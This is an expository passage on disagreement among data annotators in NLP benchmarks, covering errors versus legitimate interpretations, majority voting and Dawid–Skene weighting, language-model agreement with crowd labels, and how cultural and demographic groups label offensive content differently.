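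Annotators can stand by a mistake, though, or abandon a reasonable label after seeing that others disagreed. They often judged an explanation differently from the colleague who wrote it. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that either the writer or most of the others rejected, 92 were ones the writer did not reject. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used the writers' verdicts to define error, which avoids counting unusual readings as errors but misses mistakes that writers stand by.

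Explanations can also reveal differences between annotators who chose the same label. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) found that in about 13% of their data, annotators chose the same label based on different interpretations of the text.

### Discussing the labels afterwards

Annotators can also look at a disagreement together and work out what caused it. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this in *ToxiREX* with a dataset of Reddit comments. Three annotators had read each comment in its thread, picked its main toxic implication and answered questions about that implication, such as whom it concerned and whether it referred to the past, present or future. Software then turned each annotator's answers into a summary sentence.

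The annotators reviewed their answers to 47 English comments alongside everyone else's. They corrected their own errors, then assigned causes to the remaining disagreements by majority vote and discussion. They called answers compatible ("orthogonal" in the paper) if all were correct at once. They called a disagreement a difference of interpretation if they considered each other's readings valid. Some disagreements fitted neither category, usually because someone rejected another person's reading altogether. Where several causes applied, the table counts only the rightmost.

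| Question | Same answer from the start | Error | Compatible answers | Difference of interpretation | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom is the implication about? | 68% | 6% | 11% | 13% | 2% |
| Is it negative, neutral or positive? | 55% | 21% | 2% | 6% | 15% |
| What kind of claim is it? | 38% | 11% | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| What time does it refer to? | 34% | 4% | 38% | 19% | 4% |
| The whole summary sentence | 4% | 6% | 32% | 36% | 22% |

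The annotators' summary sentences matched for only two of the 47 comments, but errors alone explained just three of the 45 mismatches. Many of the differing summaries were compatible. For example, one comment linked an earthquake in Turkey to the president's abandonment of secularism. One annotator recorded that Muslim Turks had suffered harm, while others recorded that the president or his government had behaved badly. The comment implies both, but the task made each annotator choose one main implication. A form that accepted several would have removed the apparent disagreement.

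Errors mattered most when annotators judged whether an implication was negative, neutral or positive. On that question, errors alone accounted for 21% of cases of disagreement. The share of disagreement due to error therefore depends heavily on the question, even within one annotation project.

Schouten and colleagues conclude that their data are of high quality, but the annotators were judging their own work and may have been generous. The sample also excluded any comment if the annotators had disagreed about whether it was potentially toxic or had a toxic implication. The percentages therefore provide little evidence about disputes like the one over the ballot-box comment.

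### A model with five terms

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, combine these causes in one statistical framework, which they adapted from survey research and psychological testing. It describes the label Y that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t:

Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

The function f turns the five terms into a probability for each label. The subscripts indicate what kind of data could identify each term. For example, identifying an effect specific to one annotator and one item requires that annotator to see that item more than once.

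| Term | Meaning | Ballot-box example | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning, μ_j | How readers in general understand the item | Most readers see an insult | Many annotators on the same item |
| Individual interpretation, δ_ij | One annotator's lasting departure from the shared meaning | Ana always reads it as fair political sarcasm | The same annotators on the same item, several times |
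| Item difficulty, β_j | Whatever makes the item hard for everyone | Nobody can tell who the "genius" is | Many annotators on many items, with repeats to show whether everyone wavers |
| Annotator tendency, ρ_i | A habit that affects one person's labels across items | Ben calls most rude comments toxic | Many items per annotator, with others labelling the same ones |
| Momentary noise, σ_ijt | A passing influence on one answer | Ben is tired and misreads a word | The same annotator on the same item, several times |

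Most benchmarks have at most one label per annotator for each item, so their users cannot tell from the data whether a label reflects the annotator's settled view or a momentary lapse. Chew and colleagues recommend that developers collect repeated judgments, have the same annotators label the same items, and record information about the annotators.

If an item has only one correct label, the individual interpretation term drops out and the other terms add up on a log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance of giving the correct label. Suppose an attentive annotator scores 2 on an easy item, an 88% chance of being right. A difficult item might lower the score by 1.5, reducing the chance to 62%. A generally careless annotator (−0.5) who is also tired that day (−0.4) would score −0.4 on the difficult item, a 40% chance.

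Chew and colleagues applied the framework to the VariErr data and found that whether errors varied more across items or annotators depended on how they defined error. When they defined it as departing from the consensus, its frequency varied more across items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than across annotators (0.30). When they defined it as rejecting one's own earlier explanation, its frequency varied greatly across annotators (1.19) but barely across items (0.05). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure from consensus, but the odds that annotators would reject their own explanations were about a third lower on those items. Part of the ninefold difference follows from defining an ambiguous item as one for which annotators had accepted more than one label.

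They conclude that individual interpretations describe this task better than a single shared truth does, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They also modelled who accepted whose explanations. They said that if truth were individual, variance between labellers, and between particular pairings of labeller and judge, would be much larger than variance between items. The estimates were 0.02 for labellers and 0.23 for pairings, against 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, which may only mean that some of the four judges were stricter than others. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may also agree consistently because they share a bad habit.

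Nobody labelled the items from scratch a second time, so Chew and colleagues scored each annotation in two ways and treated the scores as two occasions. The name "momentary noise" is therefore also misleading for their results. A proper test of the framework would need a dataset in which people repeat the whole task.

### How much disagreement over chatbot answers is error?

*Diverging Preferences* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reports that annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples in two preference datasets, and that error alone accounted for less than a quarter of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues cite these figures.

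Annotators disagreed on about 31% of the answer pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 combined. The rate was about 39% for the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% for the roughly 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues left out cases in which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

The second figure seems to rest on a misunderstanding. Zhang and colleagues assigned causes to samples of the disagreements. Their "errors" category, which covered 14% of the sample from MultiPref and 24% of the one from HelpSteer2, refers to errors in the chatbots' answers, such as invented facts. It includes cases where an annotator mistakenly overlooked an invented fact as well as cases where an annotator noticed it and still preferred the answer for its clarity, which is not a mistake. The categories also overlap, since their percentages add up to about 160% for each dataset, so a disagreement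 listed under "errors" may also have had other causes.

Zhang and colleagues say that most disagreements reflected individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. This is plausible, since differences over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. But the researchers assigned these causes themselves. They didn't ask the annotators to label the pairs again or judge their earlier choices, which a test for errors would require. Outsiders' explanations can also differ from annotators' own. When Jiang and colleagues used annotators' explanations to classify the causes of disagreement in inference data, their results agreed poorly with an earlier analysis by linguists (alpha = 0.30). The share of pure annotation error in the two preference datasets is still unknown.

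### An unusual but coherent reading

One VariErr item is a good test of the distinction between error and variation. In the premise, "as he stepped across the threshold", Tommy brings a picture down hard "on his head". The hypothesis is "Tommy hurt his head bringing the picture down." Three of the four annotators chose "entailment", and one of them also chose "neutral", explaining that Tommy might have hurt someone else. The fourth chose "contradiction", reasoning that Tommy felt a strong emotion and was not hurt.

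"Neutral" and "contradiction" received one vote each, so counting votes does not distinguish them. In the second round, the annotator who had chosen "neutral" stood by their explanation, and two of the other three accepted it. The annotator who had chosen "contradiction" rejected their own explanation, and only one of the others accepted it.

"Neutral" is not an error, because "he" and "his" can refer to another man, whom Tommy ambushes as he comes through the door. That is arguably the more natural reading, since people rarely hit themselves on the head with pictures. The label might still fail a test of self-consistency, because an annotator who noticed the second man in August could easily miss him in November, but that would not make the reading any less sound.

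A coherent explanation can still rest on a mistake, however. Another premise says that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the hypothesis says that they will be delighted to see it. One annotator chose "contradiction" on the grounds that "savor" means to understand, not to enjoy. The label follows from this explanation, but the explanation gets the word wrong. The annotator later rejected the explanation. If they had accepted it, the study's definition would have counted the label as valid despite this error.

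Another annotator chose "entailment" for the same item because "savor" implies delight, and stood by that choice. Of the other three annotators, one agreed and two objected. Competent readers' judgments are good evidence of what a word means, so the two objections are a reason to recheck this label.

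## What a majority label leaves out

Suppose that 60% of a newspaper's readers would say "yes" if someone asked them whether a certain comment is insulting. A gold label that stands for most readers should then be "yes". But developers ask only a few people, and a vote of three returns "no" whenever at most one of them says yes. The probability of that is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.064 + 0.288 ≈ 0.35

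Adding two more votes barely helps because, as in the ballot-box example, a panel of five still goes against the majority 32% of the time. It takes about a hundred votes to reduce that to 2%. But on a comment that 95% of readers find insulting, three votes are nearly always enough.

| Readers who would say "yes" | Vote of three returns "no" | Vote of five returns "no" | Two panels of five give different labels |
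|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 32% | 43% |
| 80% | 10% | 6% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The last column gives the chance that a second, independent panel would produce a different gold label. For the 60% comment, the two panels are only a little more likely to agree than to disagree. The benchmark will usually still store the same "yes" for all three comments.

Publishing the vote counts would restore only some of this information. Five readers would all agree on the comment with an 80% majority a third of the time, and on the comment with a 60% majority 9% of the time.

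### Weighting the votes

The Dawid and Skene method weights each annotator's votes by their estimated reliability. It describes annotator i by a set of error rates π_i(a | k), the probability that the annotator gives label a to an item whose hidden true label is k. Nobody knows the true labels or the error rates at the start, so the method begins with a guess, such as each item's vote shares, and then alternates between two steps:

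1. Take the current guesses about the true labels as given, and work out how often each annotator departs from them.
2. Take those error rates as given, and recalculate the probability of each true label. For item j, the probability of label k is proportional to p(k) × ∏ π_i(y_ij | k), where p(k) is the share of items with true label k, y_ij is annotator i's label, and the product runs over everyone who labelled the item.

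The steps repeat until the numbers stabilize. Someone who clicks at random disagrees with every guess about equally often, so their votes soon count for almost nothing. This works well when items do have correct labels. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) reports that models of annotation had proved better than majority voting at identifying gold labels, and better than agreement coefficients at identifying poor annotators and difficult items.

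Problems arise when some items have no single correct label. Imagine that ten annotators label 200 comments as toxic or harmless without making any accidental errors. They all agree that 60 comments are toxic and 60 are harmless. The other 80 are political sarcasm, like the ballot-box comment. Seven annotators always call these toxic. The other three, who come from a community where such jokes are routine, never do.

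Going by vote shares, each sarcastic comment starts with a 70% chance of being toxic, so the expected number of toxic comments is 60 + 0.7 × 80 = 116. The three called only 60 comments toxic, so they appear to miss 48% of the toxic ones. The seven appear to miss none, although they seem to flag 24 of the 84 harmless comments (29%). For a sarcastic comment, the second step then gives

toxic: 0.58 × 1⁷ × 0.483³ ≈ 0.065

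not toxic: 0.42 × 0.286⁷ × 1³ ≈ 0.000065

After one round, a 70–30 split has become a 99.9% probability that the comment is toxic. Once the estimates stop changing, the three annotators appear to miss 80 of 140 toxic comments, or 57%. From then on, a "not toxic" vote from one of them has little effect, while the same vote from one of the seven nearly rules out "toxic".

If the developers had recruited seven people from the second community and three from the first, the method would have labeled the sarcasm harmless and estimated that the three were flagging 57% of harmless comments. In this example, "reliability" measures only how closely an annotator agrees with the largest group. The model also assumes that annotators make errors independently given the true label, so it assigns such high confidence because it treats the labels of seven people with the same outlook as independent evidence.

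### Annotators whom the vote seldom matches

Annotation projects also include people whose labels rarely match the majority vote. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, examined three datasets covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. They computed Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels. If all annotators differed slightly from a common view, their kappas should have been similar, as they were for joy. For disgust, however, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority vote.

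Some of these people may have been careless, and kappa tends to be low for labels that annotators rarely use, which may include disgust. But the kappas also overstate how well the majority vote represents each annotator, because the annotator's own label helped decide it. The datasets had only three or four labels per item on average. If three people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.5.

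Annotators in the sentiment dataset had reported their race, gender and political views, so Prabhakaran and colleagues could check which groups agreed least with the majority label. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The differences between men and women, and among conservatives (0.40), moderates (0.42) and liberals (0.38), were not significant.

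The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group, which had a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the kappas follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would agree with the majority vote more than a randomly chosen White annotator would about 45% of the time. The significance test has 2,387 degrees of freedom, more than the number of annotators in the dataset, so some people may have been counted more than once. The results are modest evidence that the vote favours one racial group and much better evidence that it leaves out the views of many individuals.

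Voting can also shrink a minority's influence well below its share of the population. Suppose a fifth of the annotator population reads a certain kind of joke differently from everyone else. If a random panel of five labels each joke, that group would have a majority, and so decide the label, on only about 6% of the jokes.

### Asking many more people

A 3–2 vote could occur because annotators disagree about the right label or because a couple of them made mistakes. Two projects collected far more labels per item to find out which explanation was more common. Both used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

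Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first. After removing unusable ratings and 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

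They reasoned that if a pair has one right answer and people miss it at random, the ratings should form a single bell curve. For each pair, they held back ten ratings, fitted a single curve and a mixture that could use several to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the ten. One curve was enough for most pairs. But for 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight, and extra curves tended to improve the predictions. People split, for example, over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

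Random errors would not produce a second cluster that reappears in new ratings, but a shared misunderstanding could. A single lopsided cluster can also need two bell curves to fit it. The 20% is therefore only an approximate count of pairs with two defensible readings.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that people disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people compared two bare words to 0.41 when they saw sentences and 0.56 when they saw a paragraph. In one example, people agreed that boating might or might not involve picnicking, but disagreed after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Reading a paragraph takes more effort, so carelessness may explain part of the increase. Still, showing annotators more of a conversation may not resolve their disagreements.

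Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the ordinary labels and collected 100 of them for each of 4,645 items. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, draws on three others. Two are the inference datasets SNLI, which uses image captions, and MNLI, which uses many kinds of text. Nie and colleagues took only the items from these on which just three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. The third is αNLI, in which people choose the better of two explanations for how a short story got from its beginning to its end. ChaosNLI includes the whole αNLI development set, with no selection for likely disagreement.

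Nie and colleagues required workers to pass a test of easy items, then included hidden checks as about one in ten of the items they saw. They blocked anyone who scored below 75% on the checks. More than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed on each check item, so this procedure removed careless workers without penalizing minority views on disputed items. The Dawid and Skene method cannot distinguish careless workers from those who hold minority views.

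| Source | Items | Original labels per item | Majority label changed | A second group of 100 chose the same majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1,514 | 5 | 25% | 94% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 5 | 32% | 86% |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 1 | 11% | 97% |

The last column comes from samples of 200 items per source. Even with 100 votes per item, the majority label was not always stable. A new group of 100 chose a different label for 14% of the MNLI sample.

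The rates for SNLI and MNLI are high because Nie and colleagues chose contentious items. Across the full development sets of about 10,000 items each, the changes amount to 3.8% of SNLI and 5.1% of MNLI. These figures are minimums because nobody relabelled all the other items. The changes also don't imply that the original annotators were careless. If every possible split of opinion were equally likely beforehand, a 3–2 vote on a two-label question would go against the population's majority 34% of the time.

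Two items each received a 3–2 vote for "must be true" from five original annotators, but 100 new labels for each gave different results. In the first, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 said that she might or might not be, so the item needed a new gold label. In the second, a person glides under a huge parachute, and the question is whether they are "falling to safety". The new labels split 50–50, so no single label could represent the item.

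Unanimous votes were a better but imperfect guide to whether new annotators would agree. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when everyone gives the same label, was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI.

### How models score on disputed items

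Nie and colleagues then sorted the items by how much people disagreed and tested the leading models of 2020, such as BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. These scores are now out of date. Part of the fall was inevitable, because a model cannot predict which label an evenly divided group will favor, however well it understands the item.

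*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 much newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. The table shows how often these models agreed with the majority of 100 people, alongside the best results from 2020.

| Source | Best model in 2020 | Range of 32 models in 2026 | Average in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 64% | 60–72% | 66% |
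| SNLI | 79% | 71–85% | 81% |
| αNLI | 85% | 84–94% | 91% |

The comparison is rough because the 2020 models had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of the same tasks, while the newer ones received only a short instruction, and Li and colleagues used a sample of the items. But the newer models are far more capable in general, so their small gain on MNLI probably reflects the labels more than the models. Grok 4.6 had the lowest agreement of all 32 models on MNLI and the highest on αNLI.

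The models also tended to disagree with the majority on the same items. All 32 did so on 38 of the 1,000 MNLI items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Either the models share readings that most people don't, or those items are unusually hard. By one measure that Li and colleagues used, the errors overlapped so much that the 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. A developer who replaced the crowd with a large panel of models could therefore get large majorities that reflect very few independent judgments.

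Changing the labels can also change models' scores, even if their answers stay the same. When *Lost in Inference* (2024) replaced the original MNLI labels with the majority label from 100 annotations per example, average accuracy across a set of language models rose by more than five points, and some models gained more than ten.

Models also match human labels less often on disputed items outside inference tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models label them using the same written instructions. They then compared the models with each researcher in turn. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed more, the models matched that researcher 89% of the time when the other two agreed with each other and 66% when they disagreed. On the other seven tasks,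 the figures were 81% and 65%. With two possible labels, guessing would match about 50% of the time. Crowdworkers also disagreed more on the texts that had divided the researchers, so the difficulty seems to lie largely in the texts and instructions.

In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) asked whether larger models handle disputed questions better. Annotators had answered five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts connected with a state election in Saxony. The researchers tested two families of open models that process video as well as text. Annotators agreed well on whether a post was political or about Saxony, so the researchers scored the models against the majority label on those two questions, using the F-score (higher is better). On the other three, they used the squared difference between the share of a model's five runs that answered "yes" and the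 share of annotators who did (lower is better). The table shows the medium-sized and largest model in each family, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Political? | About Saxony? | Intolerant? | Meant to amuse? | Meant to provoke thought? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *F-score* | *F-score* | *Squared gap* | *Squared gap* | *Squared gap* |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
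| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7B | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72B | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to lead where people agree but often trail medium-sized ones where people disagree. The table only partly supports this. The largest Gemma model did not outperform the medium one on the agreed questions, and the largest Qwen model was the best of its family on two of the three disputed questions. The reversal is clearest for intolerance, where both medium-sized models beat the larger models in their families by a wide margin.

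A model that reported 50% for every post would have an average squared gap of at most 0.25, but all four models had larger gaps on whether a post was meant to amuse. The study at least shows that a good score on a question annotators agree on is a poor guide to performance on one they dispute. However, it sorted whole questions, rather than individual posts, into agreed and disputed, so the "disputed" questions include many posts on which annotators may have agreed.

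### Deleting the disputed items

Since disputed items have unstable labels, developers may prefer to delete them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) give a good reason to in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They wanted to know whether models that scored about 95% on easy benchmarks were making mistakes on the remaining 5%, or whether those questions were faulty. They went through samples of 15 popular benchmarks, corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One question asked whether a baby in a photograph was wearing socks, but the photograph gave no way to tell.

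They removed 352 of 600 questions about images, 193 of 750 reading-comprehension questions and 27 of the 300 arithmetic word problems in the SVAMP benchmark. On eight of the 14 text benchmarks, faulty questions or answers caused at least 75% of the apparent errors made by leading models of early 2025. The remaining errors were real mistakes by the models. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

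Deletion makes sense here because most questions in these benchmarks should have one answer. A word problem that mentions both ten stalls and twenty stalls contains an error. But readers can disagree about a comment that has no such error, and deleting it removes part of what a toxicity benchmark is supposed to measure.

How developers choose which questions to delete also matters. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so an ambiguous question stayed in if every model shared the official reading. Developers who rely on annotators' votes have a different problem, as the comments at the start of this section show.

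| Rule for keeping an item | Chance of keeping the 60% comment | Chance of keeping the 95% comment |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of five agree | 42% | 98% |
| All five agree | 9% | 77% |

The looser rule often keeps the disputed comment, and when it does, the label is "no" about one time in five. Such a comment looks settled even though readers disagree about it. The stricter rule removes most of these cases but also discards almost a quarter of the comments that 95% of readers agree on.

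Some disputed items need clearer instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks, agreement among the three researchers rose from a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Deleting the disputed texts would have removed many that clearer instructions could settle.

The main objection to deleting disputed items is that deployed systems still have to handle them. A moderation system has to leave the ballot-box comment up, take it down or pass it to a person, and a benchmark without disputed comments can't test whether the system identifies the cases it should pass on. Deletion can also change which model scores higher. Suppose 30% of comments are disputed and accuracy means matching the majority of the whole population.

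| | Agreed comments | Disputed comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 55% | 83.7% |
| Model B | 94% | 70% | 86.8% |

After deletion, A wins by two points, although B would do better on the comments that people actually post.

Researchers can keep the disputed items without scoring them against a majority label. Nie and colleagues doubted that improving models' accuracy on such items was worthwhile and proposed comparing models with the label distribution instead. For researchers estimating how common something is, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 300 of 1,000 comments are clearly toxic, 600 are clearly not and 100 are disputed, the reported range would be 30% to 40%.

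Developers who delete disputed items can limit the damage by publishing those items separately, with the annotators' votes, and stating how many they removed. If annotators agree on 70% of comments, a model's score of 95% on those comments is useful, as long as nobody reports it as the score on all comments.

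## How labels differ between groups of people

Suppose a newspaper has two groups of readers, and 80% of group A but only 30% of group B would call a certain comment offensive. On a panel with equal numbers from each group, about 55% should call it offensive (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30%). On a panel with one member of group A for every four of group B, about 40% should (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30%). The majority label changes from offensive to not offensive, although the comment and each group's opinions are the same.

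| Group A's share of the panel | Panel members who say "offensive" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Not offensive |
| 40% | 50% | Tie |
| 50% | 55% | Offensive |
| 80% | 70% | Offensive |

A label distribution describes a particular population. The correct majority label for a comment can be "offensive" for a readership that is half group A but not for one that is a fifth group A, so neither mix of annotators is wrong in itself. Problems arise when developers use whoever signs up on a crowdsourcing platform, without choosing the mix, and present the result as what "people" find offensive.

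How often this matters depends on how much real groups differ, and few differ as much as A and B. The best evidence comes from studies in which different groups label the same English texts, so that differences between language versions of a benchmark can't be mistaken for differences between people.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), 4,309 people in 21 countries judged 4,554 social media comments. Each person rated 40 items on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" (0) to "extremely offensive" (4), and at least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. The comments were unusually contentious, since half were likely to divide annotators and most of the rest mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

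The team's analysis of these ratings, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. People in the Arab countries gave the highest average rating, 1.19, and those in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (which here includes China, Japan and Vietnam) gave the lowest, 0.80. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender and socio-economic status. They shrank somewhat but remained when annotators received a definition of extremely offensive language.

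A gap of 0.39 points is only about 0.3 standard deviations, because ratings varied widely within every region. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. These percentages describe how harshly people rate overall, so two regions with the same average could still disagree about particular comments.

D3CODE lists comments on which the regional majorities split four to four. One complains about transgender athletes. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania called it offensive, while those in the other four regions did not. I am wary of such examples, because a regional majority can be based on as few as three people. If readers in every region were evenly divided, the eight majorities would split four to four 27% of the time by chance, and the researchers picked their examples from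 thousands of comments.

Annotators could also answer that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Americans are unlikely to have found the English harder, so the option may have measured willingness to admit confusion. The analysis excluded these answers, which removed more labels from some regions than from others.

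### Country panels against shuffled panels

Two panels can disagree even if they come from the same population, so a study of countries needs to know how much disagreement to expect by chance. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) provide that baseline in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. For their dataset, CREHate, they collected 1,580 posts and had five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label every post as hate or not. Each country's label for a post was the majority vote of its five annotators.

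The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Labels from any two countries matched on 78.8% on average, ranging from 83.7% for Australia and Britain to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa. When Lee and colleagues ignored nationality and repeatedly drew two random panels of five from each post's 25 annotations, the panels agreed on about 81% of posts.

Random panels disagreed on about 19% of posts and national panels on about 21%, so on average nationality added little to the disagreement that small panels produce anyway. But the effect varied by pair of countries. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was seven points lower than between random panels, a gap of more than eight standard deviations, while Australia and Britain agreed more than random panels did.

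Culture may not explain all of Singapore's difference. Its annotators came from a different recruitment platform than the others, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that platforms may attract different kinds of people. The Singaporean and South African annotators also agreed least among themselves, with Krippendorff's alphas of 0.34 and 0.35, compared with 0.46 for the Americans. Lower agreement makes a group's majority labels less stable, so they would match any other group's less often.

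The choice of country also changed a model's score. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, matched 80.6% of the American labels but only 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Naming the country in the question did not help. The model's benchmark score would have differed by about six points purely because of who had labelled the posts, even though its answers were equally good or bad in both cases.

### Whose judgments do existing labels resemble?

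In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined which groups of people agree with existing gold labels. They recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. The volunteers rated 300 items from Social Chemistry, a dataset about whether actions are socially acceptable, and 300 from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. For each group of volunteers, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item and correlated the averages with the original labels.

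| Volunteers | Social Chemistry: ratings per item | Correlation | Dynahate: ratings per item | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in English-speaking countries | 27.6 | 0.76 | 13.4 | 0.70 |
| Lived longest in African or Islamic countries | 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Native English speakers | 24.5 | 0.76 | 12.1 | 0.70 |
| Other native languages | 7.2 | 0.62 | 3.4 | 0.46 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets align best with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. The number of ratings per item, calculated from their counts, is a reason for caution, because an average of 28 people's ratings is much steadier than one person's and so will correlate better with almost any other measure.

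If α is the reliability of a single rating, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of n ratings is nα / (1 + (n − 1)α), and correlations are proportional to the square root of that reliability. The English-speaking group's agreement coefficient on Social Chemistry was 0.51. Using that as α gives a reliability of about 0.97 with 28 ratings per item and 0.51 with one. The group's correlation of 0.76 would therefore have been about 0.76 × √(0.51/0.97) = 0.55 if only one member had rated each item. This is almost the same as the correlation for African and Islamic countries, so sample size alone could explain the gap.

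The evidence for the language gap is stronger. By the same calculation, seven ratings per item should have given a correlation of about 0.73, but ratings from people with other native languages gave only 0.62.

Dataset labels don't always lean towards the views of English-speaking countries. Davani and colleagues compared the original labels of the D3CODE comments with each region's majority vote and found that the match was among the poorest for Oceania and better for Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. They suggest this is because crowdsourcing relies heavily on workers in poorer countries.

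### A hundred raters on every conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) designed the study in *DICES Dataset* to avoid unequal samples. They recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for balance across age and racial groups, and asked them all to judge the safety of the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104. In a companion set of 990 conversations, each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

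Every rater in the smaller set judged every conversation, so differences between groups cannot come from seeing different conversations. White raters agreed with one another more than other groups did on two of the three measures, and Latino raters did on the third. Multiracial raters agreed with one another less on two of the three.

Even with this design, it is hard to compare groups on a single conversation. The racial groups had between 13 and 25 members. With 23 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the shares choosing a given label can reach 15 percentage points, so a gap of 25 points on one conversation could easily arise by chance. Typical datasets have three to five labels per item, which is far too few for such comparisons.

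### When the text is about the annotator's own group

People can judge content differently when it targets their own group. In *STAR* (2024), a study of attempts to make language models break safety rules, annotators judged whether a model had broken rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes in a dialogue. Members of the targeted group said that it had in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for outsiders. When the researchers analysed the two rules separately, only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant.

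Members of a targeted group sometimes rate content about their group as less toxic than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found this pattern for content about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, but found that outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found only a mild tendency for people to see more hate in posts about their own group. A developer who recruits group members to get stricter labels may therefore get more lenient ones. Group members may recognize a joke or a reclaimed slur that outsiders take for an attack.

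### What a group says about its members

A group's average does not necessarily explain what an individual member does. Even if group A finds a text more offensive on average, a particular annotator in group A may not. Social scientists call the inference from group to individual the ecological fallacy, and Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) warn against it in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*.

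If 60% of one group and 40% of another call a comment offensive, the groups' majority labels are opposite, which matters a great deal to a benchmark. But if the groups are equally large, membership explains only 4% of the variance in individual labels, and guessing each person's label from their group will be wrong 40% of the time. Even in the opening example, where the rates are 80% and 30%, membership explains about a quarter of the variance.

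D3CODE has the same pattern. The agreement coefficient was only slightly higher among North Americans (0.14) than between them and people from other regions (0.11), and both values are low.

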